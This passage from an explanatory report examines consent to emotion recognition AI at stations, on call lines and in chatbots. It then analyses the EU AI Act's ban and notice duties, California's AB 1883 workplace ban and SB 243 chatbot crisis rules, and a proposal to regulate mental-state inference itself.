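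Informed consent requires that people know, before the reading takes place, that software will infer their emotions and what will happen as a result. Georgia Tech (2025) reports that most people do not know emotion AI exists, so they would learn very little from a notice about "video analytics". A passer-by has only a few seconds to read a notice. A caller can hear a short explanation before she speaks, and a chatbot user has time to read one on the screen. But a chatbot user may know that software processes her words without realising that a classifier checks them for signs of crisis, or that a flag could lead to a message to her parents. She should also know that the reading could be wrong.

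Consent must be **specific**, because agreeing to one use does not mean agreeing to another. A passenger who accepts security cameras has not agreed to advertising research, and a caller who hears that the bank records calls for quality has not agreed to a nightly ranking of angry customers. Alerting someone else to a chatbot user's mood is very different from changing the next reply to suit it, and needs a separate question, as video did in the Montreal hospital study. Separate questions take time, and although a chatbot can spread them over several screens, a station barrier cannot.

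For consent to be free, a person must be able to refuse without losing something she needs. Commuters on ViaQuatro's line could not avoid the doors, and a customer whose card has been stolen cannot simply hang up on her bank. A chatbot user can often choose another service, but someone in crisis may not feel able to look for one.

Employees and job applicants are in an even weaker position. Roemmich and colleagues doubt that American workers can meaningfully consent to monitoring, even if they know about it. Kameswaran and colleagues call participation in AI job interviews arguably coerced, because applicants give up personal data with no guarantee of a job. Some of their participants suggested payment to legitimise consent. Payment is fair compensation for data, but it does little for an applicant who would be rejected for refusing consent.

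On a phone line, the agent's freedom to choose matters as well as the caller's. Andalibi gives the example of CallFinder, a product that analyses both customers' and agents' emotions. A customer who agrees to have her voice analysed cannot agree for the agent, who may have to take dozens of such calls a day.

People would also need to be able to withdraw their consent. A caller who changes her mind could press a key to stop the analysis, and the company could find her results by the number of the call. A chatbot could offer a setting that turns off emotion recognition and a button that deletes earlier readings. Neither measure could undo a call or an alert that had already gone out. A passer-by has the least chance of withdrawing, because the camera has analysed her before she reaches the stairs. If the station keeps only totals, nobody can find and remove her reading. She could withdraw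 if staff could trace the readings to her, but she would then lose the anonymity that was supposed to protect her.

### Signs, zones, announcements and deletion

Operators have several ways of telling people or letting them choose, and each solves a different part of the problem.

| Method | Best suited to | How someone can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Passers-by | Take another route, if there is one | Informs only those who notice and understand it |
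| Opt-in zone | Passers-by | Stay outside it | Volunteers may differ from everyone else |
| Spoken notice | Callers | Press a key or tell the agent | Useless if the only way to refuse is to hang up |
| Later deletion | Callers and chatbot users | Ask afterwards | The software has already made the reading |

A sign at the entrance is cheap, but it only informs people and does not ask for their consent. If 40 per cent of 10,000 passengers noticed one, the system would still assess 6,000 people who did not know about it. For those who did notice, walking past the sign would count as consent only if they had another way in. Cameras that are hard to see make people even less likely to know about the system. At the Liverpool conference mentioned earlier, 24 discreetly positioned cameras recorded visitors' facial movements at five to ten frames a second, according to Scientific American.

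None of the surveys or interviews described above tested how many people notice such a sign or can explain it afterwards. Any operator could find out by having staff stop 200 randomly chosen passengers just past the sign and ask what the cameras do. This would estimate the share who knew to within about seven percentage points. It takes far fewer interviews than measuring sensitivity, because everyone who passes the sign is a useful respondent. Staff should ask the question before mentioning emotions, or many passengers will claim they already knew.

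An opt-in zone comes much closer to consent. A station could mark out an area where passengers who want to take part stand in front of a camera, and use emotion recognition on no other camera. The zone must not be the quickest way to the trains, or the station would be penalising people who refuse. Its camera must not capture people walking behind the volunteers. The station could also ask the volunteers to do the interviews suggested earlier for checking the software.

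Callers do not have to look for a spoken notice. "We'd like to analyse your voice to judge how satisfied you are. Press 1 if you agree" takes about five seconds. If the caller presses nothing, the analysis should stay off, because she may have been looking for her account number. A company that fears most callers would refuse has reason to think they do not want the analysis. Roemmich and colleagues cite a survey by Zhang and others in which people were less willing to consent to video software that detects employees' moods to predict productivity than they were, on average, to the uses of video analysis in the survey.

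Deletion is worth offering alongside any of these methods, but it comes too late to replace them. People can ask for it only if they know about the reading, so a company that relies on deletion alone will receive few requests and may conclude that customers are content. NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?* quotes a researcher on voice analysis who would prefer companies to leave emotion recognition out of consumer products. The researcher sees it at best as an opt-in "fun" feature for low-stakes uses such as self-monitoring apps. That is too strict for some medical uses, but it is a sensible default for a shop or a phone line.

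### Giving the reading back

*Sensitive Pictures* (Benford, Løvlie and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at the Munch Museum in Oslo in which people chose to use emotion recognition and saw the result. Visitors chose emotions, found paintings associated with them, listened to a story in front of each one and reported how they felt. They then answered questions from a portrayal of Munch while software estimated their emotions from their faces. Each visitor received a postcard showing their emotional data, which they could interpret for themselves. The researchers interviewed 39 of the 132 members of the public who took part.

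Unlike ViaQuatro's passengers, who needed the trains to get home, these visitors chose to take part for the emotional experience. They had also reported their own feelings, so they could compare those reports with the software's estimate, and some could discuss it in the interviews.

Yet visitors tended to bring their views into line with the system's interpretation. Some may have learned something about themselves, but others may have trusted the machine more than their own memory. Interviewers therefore have another reason to reveal a reading only after the person has answered. A right to dispute a reading may also protect people less than it seems to, because some of them will accept a wrong one. Disagreeing would probably be harder for an employee whose manager has the reading than for a museum visitor who receives it on a postcard.

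## What the law forbids, permits and requires

The law can forbid inferring someone's state of mind in one setting and require it in another. The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work, so an employee there should rarely have to dispute her manager's reading of her emotions. The Act allows emotion recognition in stations and on customer calls, under conditions that take effect in stages. California passed its own workplace ban in September 2026. Several governments have begun to require certain chatbots to detect when a user may be suicidal.

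### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. According to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, the examples of emotions in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) include happiness, anger and satisfaction. An operator therefore does not escape the definition by calling its product "satisfaction measurement".

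The same recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes obvious expressions, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. A station could count smiles without operating an emotion recognition system, but not if it reported the smiling passengers as happy. Managers would probably treat the count as a measure of happiness anyway, so a regulator would need to find out how they used it.

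The definition also excludes written text. The European Commission explains in its 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans that the content of a message is not biometric data, although the way someone types can be.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does. Its definition covers personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR adds that the data must allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A camera that estimates a passenger's mood without being able to recognise her therefore handles biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. Her image is still personal data, but the operator does not need the explicit consent or other special justification that the GDPR requires for sensitive categories. The Hungarian regulator likewise treated the voices of Budapest Bank's callers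 as ordinary personal data.

Another recital, however, says the Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's. If a court took that to mean that data must allow identification to count as biometric, a company could avoid the Act's rules on emotion recognition by using software that cannot identify anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the Commission for disregarding this recital. But the Commission has the better argument, because the legislators left identification out of the Act's definition and a recital cannot override an article. The courts could still disagree, since the Commission's guidelines do not bind them.

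### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. An organisation that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets both settings broadly. Education includes admissions, and work includes online workspaces and hiring, so the ban also protects job applicants.

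The legislators gave two reasons for the ban. The first was that the technology is unreliable, not specific enough and hard to generalise. Barrett and colleagues found the same weaknesses in the research on faces. The second reason was the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. Better software could weaken the first reason, but it would not change the imbalance of power.

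The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission interprets them narrowly. A therapeutic system must be a medical device with the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules. General monitoring of stress or burnout does not qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, so a bank cannot analyse its cashiers' faces to prevent fraud. An employer that relies on either exception must show an explicit need and cannot reuse the data for other purposes.

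It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions, which the definition mentions but Article 5(1)(f) does not. Software that analyses an employee's face in video meetings to predict whether she will resign might fall outside the ban, although the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions.

The Future of Privacy Forum also considers it unclear whether the ban applies when emotion detection is a secondary function, as in a meeting transcription tool that also reports participants' moods. But the ban covers the use of such systems as well as their sale. An employer that switched on the mood reports would be using AI to infer emotions, even if the tool's main function was transcription.

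### What exposed people must be told

Outside work and education, the main new protection is Article 50(3), which since 2 August 2026 has required deployers to tell anyone exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. The duty applies whether the software analyses people immediately or later, according to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A bank that used such a system to rank callers overnight, as Budapest Bank did, would therefore have to tell them so.

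The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. They leave the form of the notice open, so a written notice, an icon or a spoken announcement can be enough if it is clear, distinguishable and accessible, according to *AI Transparency* (2026) by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. People must receive the information no later than their first exposure to the system, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. A station would therefore have to put its sign where passengers can read it before they come into the camera's view. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives examples that include a wearable that infers mood and a game that captures players' expressions, so people who bought the product themselves must also be informed.

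The notice required by Article 50(3) of the AI Act does not have to give the system's purpose. A sign reading "Emotion recognition in operation" could satisfy the article without telling passengers whether the station uses the system to find people in distress or to test adverts. The GDPR fills part of this gap by requiring organisations that collect personal data from people to tell them why. An operator that follows only the AI Act could easily put up a sign that breaches the GDPR.

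Article 50(3) does not give anyone a right to refuse, and it exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, provided there are safeguards. Other deployers that fail to inform people risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. National market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement.

### What the high-risk duties would demand

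If the Act does not ban an emotion recognition system, it classes the system as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, check their data, document the system, keep automatic logs, give deployers instructions, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, and a public railway would also have to assess the effects on passengers' fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a station that puts up a proper notice and complies with the GDPR does not have to meet them.

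In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) illustrate the work involved by trying to certify the facial emotion recognition behind RIOT, an art installation whose film changes according to the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which covers fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection.

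In an earlier attempt, the researchers had found faults in the installation's original software but could not correct them, because its developers no longer maintained it. A station that bought an abandoned product would have the same problem. This time the researchers rebuilt the model. The data contained too little information about race, age and other characteristics to test fairness, so they adapted the datasets and added demographic labels. Technical tests then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance, that a review of documents alone could have missed.

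The improved model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Autischer and colleagues had no time to assess the other four dimensions, although some of them also carried medium risk. Data protection would be hard to postpone for a camera that analyses thousands of commuters.

Even a full assessment would not have proved that the system complied with the Act, because Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the EU finalised it, and the EU's harmonised standards were still incomplete. A provider that follows these technical specifications is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal duties. A certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 would not prove compliance either, because that standard covers how an organisation manages AI rather than whether a particular system meets the rules.

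Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems, including those for emotion recognition, may assess their own compliance only if they apply harmonised standards or official common specifications. Otherwise, an independent body must assess it. Self-certification may be useful preparation, but because the standards are missing, a company could not rely on it alone until there were some to apply.

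None of these duties expressly requires anyone to ask people what they felt. The Act requires accuracy appropriate to a system's purpose but does not specify the ground truth for measuring it. A provider could report good agreement with observers' labels, equal across racial groups, for a system that reveals little about felt emotion. A regulator could still object that such labels are unsuitable if the provider sells the system as a measure of what passengers feel. The standards would be a good place to require a comparison with self-reports wherever people can give them.

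### Four systems under the Act

The table applies the rules to four kinds of system, with the call line divided between the customer and the agent.

| System | Emotion recognition under the Act | Ban | Duty to tell people | High-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station camera estimating passengers' moods | Yes | Does not apply to passengers | Yes | From December 2027 |
| Call line, customer's voice | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | From December 2027 |
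| Call line, agent's voice | Yes | Applies, with medical and safety exceptions | Yes, where an exception applies | From December 2027, where an exception applies |
| Tool that scores pain | No | Does not apply | Not under Article 50(3) | Only if it is high-risk for another reason |
| Chatbot that analyses text | No | Does not apply | Only that the user is dealing with AI | Only if it is high-risk for another reason |

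Cleaners and ticket inspectors work in the station and may pass the camera dozens of times a day. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system aimed at customers must not track employees. The operator could point the camera away from places where staff work. Software that skipped people in uniform might also help, but it would still analyse a shop assistant in her own clothes.

On a call line, the company needs to separate the two voices and analyse only the customer's. If it then judged the agent by how angry her customers sounded, the ban probably would not apply, because the company would not be inferring her own emotions. However, software that evaluates workers' performance is high-risk under another part of the Act.

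The company could also drop voice analysis and run a language model on the transcripts. If a transcript counts as written text, this would avoid the ban, the duty to inform under Article 50(3) and the high-risk rules for emotion recognition. Accuracy might not fall much, since words contributed most to recognising satisfaction in the call-centre research described earlier. The agent could therefore receive much the same score from her manager while having less legal protection.

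The exclusion of pain has a similar weakness, because fear can also raise a PainChek score, as described earlier. If a provider labelled the result "distress" instead, the tool could become an emotion recognition system without any change to the camera or the calculation. Even with the pain label, a tool is high-risk, on a separate timetable, if it counts as a medical device and needs an independent assessment under the medical device rules.

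For text chatbots, the GDPR may offer more protection than the AI Act. A flag that a user may be suicidal is probably health data, which the GDPR treats as sensitive even when it is inferred from text alone. If so, the provider would need explicit consent or another specific justification. If the chatbot also analysed the sound of the user's voice for signs of fear, the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition would apply too.

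These rules do not cover an ordinary British station. A British company that supplied emotion readings for use in the EU would have to follow them, but Britain has no comparable ban. Its version of the GDPR has the same narrow definition of biometric data. In October 2022, the ICO warned organisations about emotion analysis and said it had not yet seen any such technology that satisfied data protection requirements. An operator can still argue that its system does, and the ICO would have to examine that system before taking action.

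### California's workplace ban

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity).

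The ban is broader than the EU's in one important way, because it does not require biometric data. It covers tools that collect employees' communications, behaviour or other data by any means except direct observation by a person. An employer that used AI to look for anger in staff emails would break the ban. The law does not define "emotional state", so it is uncertain whether the term includes pain, fatigue or stress.

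The law is narrower in whom it protects. It covers employees, so it does not clearly cover job applicants. A draft from April 2026 would also have protected independent contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). Business groups objected, and the final law mentions only employees. Protecting customers on recorded calls is also outside the law's main purpose, although a lawyer might argue that software analysing a customer on an agent's call infers "an individual's" emotions.

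The safety clause is the hardest part to interpret. Under it, the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that employers may infer emotions for safety but for no other purpose. Or the condition after "otherwise" could also apply to safety tools, so that even a safety tool must not infer emotions.

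The first reading is more convincing, because under the second the clause would only repeat that the law permits whatever it does not ban. The April draft also said that a safety tool must not use AI to infer emotions, and the legislature removed those words. But the law does not define safety either, and employers could interpret the exception too broadly. A haulage company might reasonably want to know that a driver is panicking, while a call centre might claim that monitoring agents' moods protects their mental health. The European Commission's guidance rules out that kind of general wellbeing monitoring, but the Californian text has no such guidance.

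A separate exemption covers work on aircraft for national airspace and on products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. A defence company therefore cannot rely on this exemption to monitor the mood of its canteen staff unless such a law, regulation or contract requires the monitoring.

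#### Penalties and start date

An employer may have to pay up to $500 for each violation, but the law has no rule for counting violations. Suppose a company analyses the emotions of 200 agents who each take 40 calls a day. The maximum penalty is $500 if the whole system counts as one violation, $100,000 if each agent counts as one, and $4 million for a single day if each call does. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees, which may worry a large company more than the basic penalty.

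Employees probably cannot bring a case themselves. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that Senate amendments removed their private right of action. The final text still says that an employee may recover a penalty, so this is open to some dispute. GovBuddy's summary mentions lawsuits by employees and limits on facial and gait recognition, but the enacted text contains no such limits.

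AB 1883 sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

Another law in the same package, SB 947, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), an employer that relies mainly on such a system must also have a person corroborate its output. These rules could help an employee if a court accepted the use of emotion recognition for safety and her manager then used the reading against her.

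#### The dispute over a complete ban

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, gave the committee the example of emotion recognition software used on call centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana. The software checked that workers sounded happy and receptive, and showed supervisors which agents had received the most suggestions. The federation argued that such software could misinterpret cultural differences in expression and label some speech as aggressive.

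Business groups replied that a complete ban would block useful tools, including ones that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving. Most of these tools do not need to infer an emotion. Software can report that someone shouted "help" without deciding whether he was frightened or angry. A tool that flags inappropriate behaviour towards customers is a harder case, because an employer might want it to recognise hostility before anyone says anything offensive. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that other methods could do all these jobs equally well. That may be true of many of the jobs, but the group offered the committee no tests to show it was true of all of them.

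Neither AB 1883 nor the EU ban has an exception for consent. An employee who would welcome a warning that she sounds exhausted cannot make her employer's mood monitoring legal by signing a form. This limits her freedom, but an exception could harm her colleagues more, because if most of a team signed, a manager might wonder what the others were hiding. The employee can still use her own app, since both laws are aimed at organisations rather than at people who track their own moods.

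### Laws that require chatbots to notice distress

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, instead imposes a duty on operators of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Operators may not offer one without a protocol for dealing with suicidal content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the chatbot must refer her to a crisis service. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, such as a bank's. Tobey and colleagues report that Governor Newsom had signed several more chatbot bills by mid-September 2026, so SB 243 may not contain all of California's current requirements.

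New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Under both laws, an operator's duties depend on what a user expresses. The laws do not require the operator to infer hidden despair from a cheerful message, or to alert the user's family. This limit is sensible because mistaken alerts to families can do harm.

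The Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a wider duty in draft rules on humanlike AI services, published in December 2025. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become on the service. It would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide. Final rules can differ from drafts. To judge dependence, a provider has to follow the user over time, which creates a much more revealing record than detecting one alarming sentence.

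The American laws set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information about users. That count will be a poor measure of accuracy. In the earlier example of a million users, the classifier with 99.9 per cent specificity would make about 2,350 referrals. A much less accurate one could make the same number by finding only 350 of the 1,500 people in crisis and wrongly flagging 2,000 others.

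SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Regulators could use this requirement to ask operators to test their methods against clinical interviews with consenting users. Without such tests, an operator could increase its count just by showing the helpline number more often.

### When one system faces both duties

One law can require a chatbot to detect distress while another forbids using it to infer emotions. Suppose a Californian employer gives its staff a companion chatbot to support their wellbeing. SB 243 requires the chatbot's operator to respond to suicidal messages. From January 2027, AB 1883 will bar the employer from inferring employees' emotional states with AI surveillance tools, which it defines to include systems that collect communications.

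Whether the laws conflict depends partly on the safety clause. If the clause is a true exception, the employer can offer a chatbot that checks for suicidal messages. Otherwise, its lawyers would have to argue that recognising an explicit statement about suicide differs from inferring an emotional state. That argument is reasonable when an employee writes that she wants to die, but weaker when the software combines many small hints into a risk score.

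The employer can reduce the problem by choosing a chatbot that shows the employee a crisis line and sends nothing to her manager. The employer should also switch off any feature that summarises the workforce's mood, because a report that "12 per cent of the sales team is anxious" has little to do with an emergency and looks very much like what AB 1883 bans.

In the EU, a chatbot that reads only text would not break the workplace ban, but a voice chatbot might if it used an employee's tone to decide how she felt. The provider could instead transcribe her speech and look for suicidal statements in the words alone. This would miss someone whose voice was the only sign of trouble, but the experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that analysing voices would reliably identify such people. A provider that also had to assess emotions under rules like China's draft would need different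 settings for different countries.

Like the workplace bans, the chatbot laws depend little on consent. An operator must respond to a suicidal message even if the user never agreed to have her messages checked.

### Regulating the inference instead of the data

Many of these gaps exist because the law depends on where a reading comes from. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) describes an employer that receives a score calling a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score comes either from a wearable that records neural signals or from the applicant's writing and old posts. The score, its accuracy and the hiring decision are the same in both cases. If a court treated emotional instability as an emotion, the EU ban would probably cover the score from the wearable but not the one from the writing and posts.

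Horiuchi proposes a common rule for both. It would apply if technology produces or shapes a representation of a person (such as a score, label or alert), people present or use it as evidence about how she thinks, feels or intends to act, and someone could link it to her. Nobody would have to prove that the representation was correct, which is valuable because an employer can reject an applicant over a wrong score as easily as a right one.

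The duties could begin when a company designs a way to draw revealing answers out of people, increase when the system produces a reading, and increase again when somebody uses that reading. Seven yes-or-no questions, with extra tests for especially personal attributes and for manipulation, would sort permitted systems into three levels. The most serious combinations, such as covert inference used to manipulate someone in an important decision, would be presumed prohibited.

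Horiuchi separates duties about weak evidence from duties about intrusion and power, although one system can face both. A company that improved its system's accuracy would still have the duties about intrusion and power. The proposal also allows stricter treatment of neural devices that are invasive or act directly on the person, so a brain implant could face stricter requirements than an email under a common rule.

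UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology gives the idea some support. It calls for consistent ethical principles across neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, and for regulation tiered by risk. But the recommendation is not binding, and the specific questions and levels are Horiuchi's own.

The proposal would cover a call line that switched from analysing voices to analysing transcripts, and a chatbot that flagged suicidal users. It would probably also cover a pain score, because staff use it as evidence of how a patient feels. A station that kept only totals might fall outside it, because the proposal requires a link to an identifiable person. The AI Act may protect passengers better in that case, because the camera still has to process each face.

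A rule based on the source of the data is easier to apply, as Horiuchi acknowledges. An inspector can see that a headband records brain activity. Deciding whether a manager treats an "engagement score" as evidence about employees' minds could require internal documents and interviews with staff. That test would also make it harder for companies to know in advance whether the law applies to them.

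The proposed rule could also cover too much. A good chatbot replies differently to a grieving user than to a cheerful one, which may involve an internal representation of how the user feels. Horiuchi excludes general technical capability, but the rule includes "adaptive" states, so ordinary tact could sometimes fall under it. Heavy duties might then discourage a small provider from letting its chatbot respond to sadness at all. The levels are meant to prevent this, but Horiuchi presents them as a way of classifying cases and has not tested whether they produce good results.

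AB 1883 suggests that a rule covering many sources can be short if it applies to only one relationship. It bans emotional inference from employees' faces, voices and messages without using seven questions or three levels. The rule can be this simple because the legislature was willing to forbid nearly every use by employers. A law for hospitals or chatbots would have to distinguish helpful inferences from harmful ones and need something closer to Horiuchi's questions.
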